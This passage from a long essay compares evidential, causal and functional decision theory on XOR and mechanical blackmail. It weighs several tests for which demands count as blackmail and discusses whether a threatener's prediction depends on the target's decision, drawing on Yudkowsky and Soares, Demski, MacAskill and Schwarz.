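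Yudkowsky and Soares say that this does not help Eve at all with the termite letter. Termites do not make anyone want to pay a predictor, so she has no urge to notice. Before the letter comes, her inclination to pay and the state of her house are unrelated. The letter connects them because the predictor sends it only for certain combinations of the two. Similarly, if a friend tosses two coins and phones only when exactly one lands heads, anyone who gets the call can look at either coin and know how the other landed, though neither affected the other.

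The second defence is ratification, from Richard Jeffrey's 1983 work. The agent should choose an act that still looks best supposing she has finally decided on it. Suppose Eve has decided to pay and asks whether refusing would now be better. Refusing would still be evidence of termites, since the predictor never errs, so she sticks to paying. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she pays even if she knows that she will.

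That conclusion requires a predictor who foresees the act itself, including any last-minute slip. If he could read only her settled decision, and she knew that decision as well as he did, the defences would work. She could infer from the letter that her house was clean if she had decided to pay, and infested if she had decided to refuse. Either way, the inference would hold whatever she then did, so refusing would save her $1,000. Eve's trouble therefore comes from a predictor who knows something about her coming act that she does not, as the infallible predictor in the original case always does.

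The one remaining way to stop the EDT agent from paying is to make her certain that she will refuse. She then cannot condition on paying, so refusal is the only option left. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this proposal with an argument borrowed from Joyce. If an EDT agent does well only when someone else has already worked out the best act and convinced her that she will choose it, EDT is not functioning as a theory of choice.

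Yudkowsky and Soares trace the failure to the use of ordinary conditioning to imagine alternatives, and they offer a simpler example. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, after which she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose Eve, who follows evidential decision theory, believes that she nearly always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1, which makes her belief accurate. Carl, who follows causal decision theory, and Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, would just take the $100. If someone had told them that they do so only when struck by a ray, that prediction would turn out to be wrong.

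### Why Carl and Fiona refuse

Carl reasons that the termites come before his act in the causal order, so their probability is the same whether he pays or not. Paying would only cost him $1,000. Since he knows that he refuses, he can infer from the letter that he has termites, and he still refuses.

Fiona reasons that if her decision function returned "pay" on receiving the letter, the predictor would write to her only if her house had no termites. If the function returned "refuse", he would write only if the house had them. The output changes her chance of getting a letter but not her chance of having termites, so she compares the two average losses in the table and refuses, because refusing has the lower average loss.

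Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between Fiona and Carl by asking each, after the termites are found, what would have happened if they had paid. Fiona answers that no letter would have come. Carl answers that he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would also have lost $1,000. His answer implies that a predictor who never errs would have made an error. This does him no harm here, but the same reasoning about alternatives leads him to pay in mechanical blackmail.

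Refusing to pay in XOR blackmail therefore doesn't require the fifth premise of the argument for refusing, that the target should follow the best policy even after the threat has arrived. Carl rejects that premise and still keeps his money. Someone who finds it obvious that the homeowner should throw the letter away has a reason to doubt EDT, but still needs another reason to refuse a real blackmailer.

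### When the predictor makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares call it a trivial exercise to replace the infallible predictor with a fallible one, and leave it to the reader. Suppose that he predicts her response correctly with probability a, whatever her policy and whether or not she has termites. A payer now gets a letter when her house is clean and he is right, or when it is infested and he is wrong. Her average loss is

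pD + c × [(1 − p)a + p(1 − a)]

and the refuser's is still pD. The expression in square brackets is the chance that a letter reaches the payer. It is a probability, so it can't be negative, and no value of a makes paying the better policy. Even a predictor who tossed a coin would collect from her half the time.

In mechanical blackmail, a mistaken threat ruins someone who refuses to pay, so Fiona has to consider how often mistaken threats would come. A mistaken termite letter does a refuser no harm, because she would ignore it anyway.

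Accuracy does matter to Eve, because it determines how strongly her act indicates termites. Suppose she is still unsure what she will do when she makes this calculation, and the rumor is as likely to be true as false. Then she pays even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time. The chance of losing $1,000,000 to termites is 51% given that she refuses and 49% given that she pays, so she expects to lose $510,000 by refusing and $491,000 by paying, including the $1,000 payment. This bears out Soares's guess, in the MIRI exchange, that the problem can still arise at 51% accuracy if termites cost enough more than the payment.

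The figures in Evidential Blackmail are much more fragile. A scandal is so unlikely to begin with that, if the researcher is right 99% of the time, the probability of a scandal given a message and a refusal is only about 28%. The expected loss is then about $43 million, less than the $100 million he wants.

| Researcher's accuracy | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | EDT agent holding the message |
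|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100.2 million | $0.6 million | pays |
| 99% | $99.2 million | $0.6 million | refuses |
| 90% | $90.3 million | $0.6 million | refuses |
| 50% | $50.6 million | $0.6 million | refuses |

In the 2015 version, the EDT agent starts paying when the predictor is about 99.8% accurate, so an evidential decision theorist could fairly complain that the example works only with a nearly perfect predictor. The termite version avoids that complaint because the demand is small and the loss is huge.

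### What can be said for EDT

EDT has advantages despite this bad result. One, listed in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, is that probabilistic independence is clearly defined, while philosophers have long struggled to define causal influence. Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy. The logical dependence that FDT relies on is even harder to define.

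EDT agents do better in some cases. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support CDT but that the philosopher Arif Ahmed has found examples that favor EDT, so neither theory is right in every case. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case and credit Ahmed with similar worries. Death, who predicts people perfectly, will be waiting for a man in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin that would give him an even chance of escape. A CDT agent turns it down because he evaluates each city as though Death's location didn't depend on his choice, and so calculates that he already has at least an even chance. An EDT agent buys the coin because he sees that without it he will die in either city.

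The most direct defence of EDT against the termite letter is to let it choose a policy before any letter arrives. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski writes that he had long thought XOR blackmail the main effective argument against EDT, but that an updateless version of EDT solves it. Before any letter arrives, learning that she will be a refuser gives Eve no evidence about termites. She compares the expected cost of a policy of paying, pD + (1 − p)c, with that of refusing, pD, and refuses.

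An agent can therefore avoid paying in two separate ways. Carl updates on the letter but does not treat his act as evidence about the termites. An updateless Eve treats her choice of policy as evidence but does not update on the letter. Fiona neither updates on the letter nor treats her act as evidence, though this case gives no reason to think she needs both precautions. Since Demski wants an updateless theory anyway, he no longer counts this case as a reason to prefer CDT's way of imagining alternatives over EDT's.

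Demski devised a case about robots that do not know their own preferences. Half of them enjoy smoking, which is worth 10 to them, and for the other half smoking is worth −1. A hunter has a list of the robots that enjoy it and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke, which is worth −100 to each. A robot can use its preferences to calculate the value of an act but cannot inspect them, so smoking is evidence that it is on the list. CDT robots that enjoy smoking smoke, while EDT robots that enjoy it almost never do. They smoke about one and a half times as often as the robots that dislike it, which smoke only by accident, so a smoker is 60% likely to be on the list instead of 50%. The extra 10% chance of losing 100 exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking. Demski argues that choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because the robots have no starting point with less knowledge to go back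 to.

A commenter on the post replied that CDT can also go wrong when an agent doesn't know its own preferences. He changed the payoffs so that smoking is pleasant for a robot that is about to be destroyed and makes any other robot ill. An EDT robot that finds itself inclined to smoke can infer that it is on the list, and rightly smokes, while a CDT robot that thinks it has an even chance of being on the list abstains. Another commenter thought the CDT robot was right to be careful.

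Demski answered with a rule meant to keep the good part of each theory, though he called it somewhat contrived. The agent first supposes that she performs an act and updates her beliefs about its causes, as Eve would. Then she holds those beliefs fixed and asks how much better the act is than the alternative, as Carl would. With the termite letter, if she supposes that she pays, she infers that her house is clean and that refusing would have left her $1,000 better off. If she supposes that she refuses, she infers that it is infested and that paying would have left her $1,000 worse off. Both comparisons favor refusing, so she correctly refuses.

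## Which demands count as blackmail

The termite letter contains no threat, but most demands do involve some harm if the target refuses, so a target who means to refuse all blackmail has to decide which demands count. If his definition is too broad, he will turn down good bargains and defy people who were only warning him, and if it is too narrow, he will go on paying people who threaten him because he pays.

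Suppose four parties each make a demand. A seller will walk away unless the buyer pays $500 for her bicycle. An employee will quit unless her boss gives her a raise. A robber will shoot his victim unless he gets the wallet. A state will bomb its neighbor's ports if the neighbor invades. Most people would call only the robber an extortionist, but it is hard to say why in terms a decision theory could use.

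### Blackmail, extortion, threats and deterrents

*Blackmail / Extortion*, a short LessWrong reference page by Ravid and Raemon, defines extortion as threatening someone to get something from them, and blackmail as the narrower case in which the threat is to publish information about them. By that definition, mechanical blackmail is blackmail, but the robber commits only extortion. Decision theorists tend to call both "blackmail", and the argument for refusing never depends on whether there is a secret.

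Threats are a wider class than either. The lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) treat threats and promises as conditional moves that can be used for deterrence, which aims to keep someone from doing something, or compellence, which aims to make them do it. The robber's threat is an example of compellence, and the threat from the state with the bombers is an example of deterrence. In a passage from his book reproduced in *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road makes a passive threat and has the advantage that the other driver decides whether they collide. A driver who threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves does not have this advantage.

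### The button and the piano

The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of a threat. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, he ends up $9,000 better off and Alice $1,500 better off than if he refuses and she presses it.

Now suppose that Alice has no button but owns a piano. It would be worth $10,000 to Bob, and if he doesn't take it she must pay $500 to have it hauled away. She asks him for $1,000. Compared with refusing, buying the piano makes Bob $9,000 better off and Alice $1,500 better off. In this sense, according to the essay, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Someone who looked only at Bob's two options could not tell the button case from the piano case. Nesov (2010),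 in the LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, jokes that a threatener would then be offering "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

The two cases differ when Bob compares them with never having been approached by Alice, which would have left him with $10,000 and no piano. Buying the piano leaves him $9,000 better off than that, and paying her not to press the button leaves him $1,000 worse off.

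### Worse off than what?

That comparison gives the baseline test, which Nesov states in terms of a default, or what happens if the other party does nothing. In blackmail, the other party's decision leaves the target with two options, both worse for him than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer. In ordinary bargaining, the default is worse for the person receiving the offer than the options offered.

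The test works well for three of the four demands. A buyer whose seller walks away is no better or worse off than before. A robber's victim loses either his wallet or his life, both worse than being left alone. The neighbor of the armed state keeps the default by staying at home, so only one of its options is worse, and the state is not blackmailing it. The employee's case is harder. If her boss's default is that she goes on working at her present wage, both the raise and her departure make him worse off, and she is a blackmailer. If his default is a firm without her, she is only stating the wage she would accept.

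Readers of Nesov's post soon found more cases of this kind. When firefighters strike, the union and city hall can each accuse the other of endangering people. A passer-by who asks $1,000 to rescue a drowning child is offering the parents a trade if the default is that he walks on, but blackmailing them if the default is that decent people rescue children.

Parfit's driver in the desert, whose $1,000 fare Fiona pays, resembles the passer-by. An agent who found the price outrageous, classed it as blackmail and refused on principle would die in the desert. Governments disagree about defaults too. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington treated a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default and saw Moscow as changing it. Moscow's default was that a great power could station missiles with its allies, as the Americans had done in Turkey, so each side could sincerely describe its own demand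 as a deterrent and the other's as blackmail.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests defining the default more exactly, as what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. The essay also gives an awkward case for this definition. Some countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would walk past by default, so the legislature is threatening him with something worse than his default and technically counts as an extortionist.

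Nesov questioned why a target should measure anything against the default. By the time the target is weighing a demand, he knows that the default did not happen, so it is as counterfactual as a world in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster gives him $1,000. A commenter replied that the blackmailer would have left the target alone if the target had convincingly resolved not to pay, whereas no resolution of his would bring the Monster into existence. That reply relies on the second premise of the argument for refusing, that the threatener's expectation depends on the target's decision.

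### Would she do it anyway?

Another commenter proposed that the default is what the other party would do if she thought the target could not respond to incentives. Under the incentive test that follows from this, a demand is blackmail if the threatener would not cause the harm if she knew the target ignored such demands. The test is close to the first premise, that the threatener makes the threat only if she expects payment.

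The robber wants money and doesn't want to be hunted for murder, so he would leave alone a victim he knew would never hand over a wallet. The desert driver would drive off without a passenger who would not pay, so she is not a blackmailer, and Fiona is right to pay her. The passer-by at the pond is a blackmailer only if he would have saved the child without payment.

Whether the seller's ultimatum counts as blackmail depends on the least she would accept, which the buyer can't see. If that is $500, she walks away from a lower offer whatever he is like. If she would take $400 and hopes that firmness will bring her more, a buyer known to ignore ultimatums gets the bicycle for less, and her ultimatum is blackmail. Similarly, an employee who says she will leave is giving a warning if she has a better job waiting and making a threat if she would stay anyway. By this test, a good deal of ordinary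 haggling contains some blackmail. That is less absurd than it sounds, since a buyer does gain from a reputation for ignoring ultimatums. But he can't push the price below what the bicycle is worth to its owner, while a robber's target can hope to push the payment down to nothing.

The incentive test and the baseline test disagree about railway companies. A reader recalled that in the nineteenth century they fitted third-class carriages with deliberately uncomfortable benches so that passengers would pay for second class. Under the incentive test this is blackmail, because the companies would have had no reason to make the benches uncomfortable if passengers had ignored them. Under the baseline test it isn't, because a third-class passenger still prefers the train to having no train.

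The incentive test has an odd consequence for sadists. A robber who enjoys shooting people would shoot a victim who ignored him, so his demand amounts to an offer to give up a pleasure for a fee, and the victim may do well to accept. The commenter who proposed the test saw that this gives people a motive to make themselves sadistic, so that their threats will look like offers. He answered that nobody would do this unless they expected him to respond to incentives, so he can apply the test to that earlier choice too. Victims probably can't often trace a robber's tastes back that far, and a threatener who has bound herself in advance raises the same difficulty.

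Critics in the thread also asked what an agent who can't respond to incentives would do. Nesov pointed out that such an agent might give away $1,000 by default, in which case children would not drown.

The incentive test gives its worst result in the state's case, where the deterrent counts as blackmail. Once the neighbor has invaded, bombing its ports may gain the state nothing, and if the state had known that the neighbor ignored such warnings, it would have had no reason to bomb.

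### Harm that costs the threatener, and norms

Gauthier defines a sincere threat as one where the retaliation hurts both parties. This suggests a test on which a demand is blackmail if the harm would also leave the threatener worse off. The test is good at recognising threats that need some commitment behind them, since a person who profits from the harm needs none. It mostly agrees with the incentive test, because someone who loses by a harm has no reason to inflict it on a target she can't influence.

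The two tests give different answers when others are watching. A gangster may lose by burning down the shop of an owner he knows will never pay, and still do it because other shopkeepers will see the fire. An audience can also hurt the threatener. Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, considers a negotiator who ruins a deal to prove that she meant what she said. Other people then offer her fewer and worse deals, so he thinks brinksmanship is much easier to resist than extortion.

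A photographer who could sell compromising pictures to a newspaper for $5,000, but asks their subject for $6,000, would lose nothing by publishing. Nearly everyone would still call this blackmail. Comparing the two sides' losses doesn't help identify blackmail either. Slantchev sets out to disprove the common claim that carrying out a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the threatener.

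Lawyers use norms to decide which demands count as blackmail. Herring's textbook *Criminal Law* (2020) discusses a gardener, Bill, who has borrowed Angelina's bicycle and won't return it. Angelina threatens to withhold his salary until he does. Herring concludes that she has apparently not committed blackmail, because she is entitled to ask for her bicycle and believes that both the demand and her way of enforcing it are warranted. A norm can also forbid a combination of acts while allowing each one separately. The economist Walter Block, quoted by a reader of Nesov's post, observed that it is legal to tell an embarrassing secret and legal to ask for money, but a crime to combine them.

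The norm test sorts the four demands as most people would.

| Who makes the demand | Baseline test | Incentive test | Cost test | Norm test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | not blackmail | blackmail if she would take less | blackmail if she would take less | not blackmail |
| Employee | depends on whether the default is that she stays | blackmail if she would rather stay | blackmail if she would rather stay | not blackmail |
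| Robber | blackmail | blackmail unless he likes shooting | blackmail unless he likes shooting | blackmail |
| State | not blackmail, if peace is the default | blackmail if bombing gains it nothing | blackmail if bombing gains it nothing | not blackmail, if it may defend itself |

The norm test leaves out what the target needs to know, which is whether a policy of refusing would have prevented the threat. Knowing that kidnapping is wicked does not tell a family whether this kidnapper would have stayed away if they were known never to pay. Norms also help little when the parties accept different ones. Nesov suspected that "blackmail" is not a simple property of a situation. He hypothesized that people feel they are being blackmailed when some part of their mind has already worked out that they should not cooperate. "Don't respond to blackmail" would then be poor advice for anyone who had to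 calculate the answer, because the hard part is working out which demands count as blackmail.

### Whom the target wants to attract

It may be better to ask what the target's policy encourages. A commenter on Nesov's post wants the threatener to pick someone else and the trader to pick him. Another reader explained that if he cooperates with blackmailers, people will put more effort into digging up dirt on him and kidnapping those he loves, whereas if he trades, people will put more effort into acquiring things he might want. *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses this difference to explain why extortion and bargaining feel so different despite their identical payoffs. Paying an extortionist $10,000 may cost far more than that if others hear of it.

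Refusing is the better policy when r × D is smaller than q × c, where r and q are the rates at which refusers and payers receive threats. With Alice's button, the damage D is $10,000 and the payment c is $1,000, so refusing is better only if refusers receive fewer than a tenth as many threats as payers. With the piano, refusing leaves Bob no worse off than if he had never met Alice, but accepting gains him $9,000, so he wants to be known as a buyer. As one reader noted, refusing to pay a company for its services doesn't help either, because the company has no incentive to serve such a person for free.

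Nesov eventually guessed that a person is being blackmailed when he wishes the situation weren't happening and the correct actions are those that make it as improbable as possible. The target accepts a worse result in the actual situation to make that situation less likely. A critic replied that this describes the blackmailer too, since someone who threatens a nuclear strike that would doom both sides also commits himself to a terrible course so that it will probably never happen. Nesov answered that the blackmailer can still choose not to blackmail anyone. He can change how good the alternatives are, while the target can change only how probable they are. The critic asked for a worked example, but the exchange ended without one.

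If blackmail is defined in terms of the best policy, "don't respond to blackmail" becomes "rather tautologically true", as one reader said of a similar proposal. This weakness does little damage to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because Fiona never asks whether a letter is blackmail. She compares the average results of paying and refusing, and that calculation leads her to refuse the blackmailer and pay the desert driver. The rule "refuse blackmail" at most summarizes how such calculations come out when the premises hold, and an agent who applied it to every unpleasant demand would often do worse than Fiona.

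### One party's deterrent is another's threat

The armed state's neighbor can make the same calculation and conclude that the deterrent is a threat to ignore. Suppose the neighbor becomes known for ignoring threats of retaliation, and the state promises retaliation only because it expects the promise to work. The state then has no reason to make the promise, and the neighbor can invade without being bombed.

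Criminals could apply the same reasoning to the law. In the discussion of Nesov's post, one commenter worked out a definition of blackmail that includes punishing someone for a crime, and wasn't sure that this was a problem. Another reader was more troubled, since being put in prison is surely not the default. He had fallen back on refusing blackmail from everyone except certain organisations, but he called this rule very ugly because he couldn't say which organisations to exempt.

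The issue has come up most sharply over *planecrash*, a long online story that Yudkowsky co-wrote. In its imagined society, dath ilan, people learn decision theory as children and refuse to give in to threats. They also keep deterrents of their own, and readers have objected that the same commitment can look like a threat or a deterrent. A negotiator who will reject any offer below half and someone who announces that he will ignore all threats have both committed to act against their own interest unless the other side gives way. If two such people disagree about which of them is making the threat, neither yields and both suffer the harm.

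One reply comes from the story, where dath ilan's government imposes only penalties that it would have an incentive to impose after someone had broken the law. It would lock up a thief to prevent his next theft, but it would not ruin him at great public expense as an example to others. Under the incentive test, the penalties it does impose are not threats. But a government that followed this rule strictly would have to give up every penalty whose only use is deterrence, including bombing the ports after the invasion has succeeded. UDT is more permissive, since it can recommend that a victim of theft hunt down the thief at a loss to herself. This policy helps her against thieves who weigh consequences, but not against those who have resolved to ignore it.

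A second reply appeals to fairness. Suppose one person proposes how to split $10, the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder offered $3 can accept with a probability slightly below 5/7. The proposer, who would keep $7, then expects a little less than the $5 she could have had by proposing an even split. The responder's occasional rejections hurt them both, but they only keep her from gaining by an unfair offer and don't get him more than a fair share.

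This works as long as the two agree on what is fair. Suppose a highwayman tells a silk merchant that he will burn the silk unless he gets part of it. If half is fair, a merchant who meets several highwaymen on one road will soon be out of business. The Shapley value, a standard formula that gives each party its average contribution to the joint result, doesn't settle what is fair, because it depends on what the merchant would have had on his own, which is also in dispute. The formula gives the highwayman nothing if the merchant would have kept his silk, and half if the silk would have been burned.

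*Factors of extortion scenarios* instead judges the practice of extortion as a whole, not the single demand. Extortion destroys value on the whole, so agents who don't know whether they will make threats or receive them have a reason to want less of it. Retaliation against harmful acts can keep people cooperating, so most agents have a reason to want it available. Suppose Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. Bob's button harms both of them, as hers does, but pressing it counts as retaliation because he would do so only after she had harmed him.

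The essay extends this to updateless agents. Before such an agent knows which role it will have, it may think it is as likely to be threatened as to threaten others. If other agents decide in much the same way, it has a reason to adopt a policy of never extorting anyone and to keep it even when extortion would be profitable. This is probably the most promising of the replies, because it derives the difference between a threat and a deterrent from the agents' own interests. But it requires the agents' decisions to be strongly correlated and the agents to agree about who harmed whom first, and two states can each be sure that they are only retaliating. In October 1962 Moscow and Washington avoided having to settle that question by making a bargain in which the Soviet missiles left Cuba and, under a secret understanding, the American missiles left Turkey.

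## When a threatener's prediction depends on the target's decision

The argument's second premise is that the threatener's expectation depends on the target's decision. This is true by stipulation in mechanical blackmail, but some real threateners would expect the same thing whatever the target was going to do.

An FDT agent asks whether the threatener would have made a different prediction if his decision function had returned "refuse" instead of "pay". If her prediction would have been the same, he treats it as fixed, as a CDT agent would.

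### From source code to hearsay

The prediction depends most closely on the target's decision when the threatener runs the target's own code, as the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail can. Yudkowsky and Soares approach this case through a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who reason alike and sit in separate rooms. An FDT agent cooperates because her twin is going through the same reasoning and will reach the same conclusion. A predictor's accurate model of someone is, in effect, that person's twin. When a threatener runs the target's code on the input "letter", the output is the target's own answer, so he should refuse.

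The threatener's model of the target doesn't have to be exact. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) analyzes a prisoner's dilemma in which the two players' decisions match only 80% of the time. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. Cooperating then yields 5.8 on average and defecting 5.2, so an FDT agent still cooperates.

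A threatener without the target's code can still reason about how he decides. If she knows that he follows CDT, she can work through Carl's argument herself and conclude that he will pay. She never runs his decision function, but her conclusion is about its output, and a competent reasoner would have reached a different conclusion if that output had been different. An FDT agent therefore refuses her too.

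This kind of dependence can also hurt people who follow FDT. A threatener who knows only that the target follows FDT is predicting what FDT recommends to everyone who follows it. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* uses the same dependence in an odd case. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children, and followers of FDT end up with much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT.

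The dependence can also fail if the target can calculate the threatener's prediction. Abram Demski raised this problem in comments on a draft of MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In some toy formal models, theories like FDT fail on problems called Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent can calculate what a weaker predictor will conclude. Once he knows the prediction, he treats it as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so she leaves box B empty. A target who could calculate his threatener's prediction might likewise treat the threat as settled and pay.

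Most people who make threats have neither the target's code nor a theory of how he decides, but they may know how he has behaved before. Topper argues that modelling an opponent's decision function is very similar to the familiar game-theoretic idea of judging him by his reputation. Each thing a player does reveals a little about how he decides, which others use to predict what he will do next. In the classical account, what he does in this round can affect only his reputation in later rounds. But unless he is completely opaque, his opponent can also see something of how he is deciding now, from his face if he is a person or from his code if he is a program. His plans then affect how his opponent treats him in this round. Topper's example is Parfit's driver in the desert, with a lie detector that is right only 70% of the time. A passenger who would cheat her loses $700,000 on average, before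 he has had a chance to cheat, while one who would pay loses $300,700.

The comparison fits a threatener who can see the target better than it fits one who has only his record. Suppose the target has paid three blackmailers and has now resolved never to pay again. A fourth who relies on his record will threaten him despite his resolution. If the same decision function produced those payments in much the same circumstances, then supposing that it returns "refuse" means supposing that he refused the first three as well, and the fourth would have found a different record. If he was following some other rule at the time, his record does not depend on his present decision function, so FDT gives him no reason to refuse on the basis of his record. He may still have an ordinary causal reason to refuse, since paying invites further demands, and even Carl might refuse for that reason. Schwarz rules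 out this reason by stipulating that the target will never be in a similar situation again.

The last kind of threatener knows only what people like the target usually do. MacAskill describes a predictor who has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. By asking only about nationality, she can do better than chance without anything like a model of the agent's reasoning. An FDT agent would regard the correlation as merely statistical and take both boxes. The equivalent blackmailer has found that dentists usually pay, so she writes to dentists. A dentist who follows FDT pays, because he reasons that she would have written to him whatever he decided.

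MacAskill considers this a serious failing. He argues that most ways of predicting people are like this and that the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Several readers replied that taking both boxes is plainly right here. One pointed out that an Englishman has no hope of the million if the predictor never gives it to the English, so he may as well take the $1,000. A MIRI researcher proposed asking whether the predictor uses features that the agent can control by deciding or features that he can't, such as being Scottish. For blackmail, at least, the readers have the stronger argument, because a refusal can't deter a threatener who couldn't have foreseen it.

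Even a crude regularity can depend slightly on the target's decision. Demski imagined that 10% of Scots had read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this was connected with how they choose. If one of these Scots supposes that he chooses differently, he should perhaps suppose that the other readers do too, though 10% may be too few to change what the predictor expects of Scots. Similarly, if many dentists reason exactly as this one does, they refuse if he does, and writing to dentists becomes less profitable.

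FDT agents cooperate with their twins because the twins' decisions depend on the same reasoning, and without such dependence they have no general tendency to cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor fills box B whatever she expects the agent to do, an FDT agent takes both boxes. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, the agent defects. Similarly, a threatener can study her target without her prediction depending on his decision. If she can't tell a man who will refuse from one who only says he will, and she writes to anyone who seems half likely to pay, both men get the same number of letters.

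An agent's other opponents can change this advice. He would cooperate with the rock if he expected most of his opponents to cooperate only with people who are kind to rocks. Similarly, if a target can't distinguish a threatener who ignores his decisions from the many who take them into account, he may do well to refuse her.

### Where the dependence begins

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes abruptly at arbitrary points. Imagine a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, that inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in it. An FDT agent treats this as a mere regularity and takes both boxes. Now suppose that another person looks for the condition and puts in the money if she finds it. She seems to be a predictor, so FDT presumably now favors taking one box. MacAskill asks why her involvement should matter so much, and how much she has to understand about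 what she is doing. If the mechanism gradually became more complicated and more like an agent, a tiny physical change would at some point reverse the advice.

Demski, a MIRI researcher, denied that the first change matters. The condition still comes before the decision, both logically and in time, so an FDT agent would take both boxes whether or not anyone looked for the condition. He noted that any rule for picking the best option has jumps. For example, if one hotel slowly raises its price, a traveller will at some point switch abruptly to another. He added that CDT's advice also jumps when an agent is unsure which of two causal structures he is in and his confidence shifts slightly.

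These replies are convincing if dependence comes in degrees. As a blackmailer's forecast follows the target's decision less closely, the rate r at which refusers receive threats rises toward the payers' rate q. FDT switches from refusing to paying when r × D exceeds q × c. The two policies are equally good at that threshold, so a target who chooses the wrong one near it loses very little. The replies are less convincing if the target must decide whether there is any dependence at all, since Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for borderline cases.

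### Whether two processes run the same algorithm

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. His doubt applies even when a threatener runs the target's code, which looks like the clearest case of dependence. He describes a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign where the ordinary one shows none, and none where the ordinary one shows one. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator works out the sum and then displays the negative of the answer. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as the ordinary one in a different notation. MacAskill thinks that which algorithm each calculator runs depends only on how someone chooses to read the display.

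If so, whether a threatener's simulation is running the target's algorithm is also a matter of interpretation, and FDT gives no definite advice. MacAskill adds that most theories of physical computation allow one process to run many algorithms. If some part of the US economy had the same structure as the target's decision function, then supposing that the function gave a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different.

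A commenter replied that the algorithms need only be isomorphic, not identical, meaning that one can translate each one's outputs into the other's. If the agent's simulation answers in French, its "deux boîtes" corresponds to his "two boxes". The agent and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but those differences don't matter because the contents of the boxes don't depend on them.

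In a blackmail case, the threatener supplies the translation by writing a letter after seeing some outputs and not others. The target can call the outputs that lead to no letter "refuse", whatever symbols they consist of. This doesn't help with the economy, where nobody is reading the output. Demski agreed that a successful account must not have that consequence, and he considered it one of the main obstacles to finding one. He was less worried by indeterminacy itself, because a Bayesian already regards the probabilities in a decision problem as partly subjective. He also thinks that we need facts about which computations are running anyway, for example to decide whether an organism is suffering. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a computation is, and say that their talk of a function that both parties implement is only meant to simplify the exposition.

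### Supposing that one's function had returned something else

Even when two processes clearly share an algorithm, the FDT agent has to suppose something mathematically false. Schwarz says there are no good models for this. Mathematicians do suppose impossible things, such as a largest prime, in order to refute them, but they then accept everything that follows, including contradictions. Since anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, an FDT agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if his function returned "refuse", he would get no letter, and also that he would get one.

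Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would remain coherent. The agent is presumably still certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the function doesn't return "refuse", yet he is also certain that it does. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic constraints on preference, applies to FDT as well as CDT, but the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. Schwarz also worries that the supposition covers every occasion on which anyone gives FDT that input, and it is unclear what else would change. For example, if FDT had returned "refuse" to this blackmailer, it might not have returned "pay" to the driver in the desert. The target might then choose how to answer the blackmailer because of how that answer helped him in the desert.

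Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They would ideally have an operator that takes any logical sentence and works out what the world would be like if it were true. They say it isn't clear how to define one, so their formula relies on the graph of dependences instead, and they call learning such graphs perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Topper, who defends the theory, says the same. Yudkowsky and Soares also show that the agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. Using a different function is not impossible, but the predictor has modelled the one she really uses. She would therefore have to imagine everyone who predicts her forecasting as if that function behaved like the other one, which requires the same impossible supposition.

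They nevertheless regard the difficulty as technical, because an FDT agent only needs answers to questions such as how this predictor's forecast would change, not a complete theory of impossible suppositions, and people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. The graph also helps with Schwarz's first worry, since an agent who resets one variable and follows the arrows leading from it doesn't deduce everything that follows from a falsehood. But "refuse" leads to "no letter" only because someone has drawn the arrow. MacAskill calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note" because it lacks an account of which arrows to draw.

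In a 2019 comment, Demski pointed to two pieces of progress. The first, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows, so it answers part of the worry about coherence. But so far it had produced only a way of supposing things that is closer to EDT's, which gives FDT's answers in some problems but not in general. The second, modal UDT, uses the logic of provability to give a deterministic agent a well-defined set of possible worlds, based on what it can prove. Demski called it a toy model but thought it showed that the idea had some merit.

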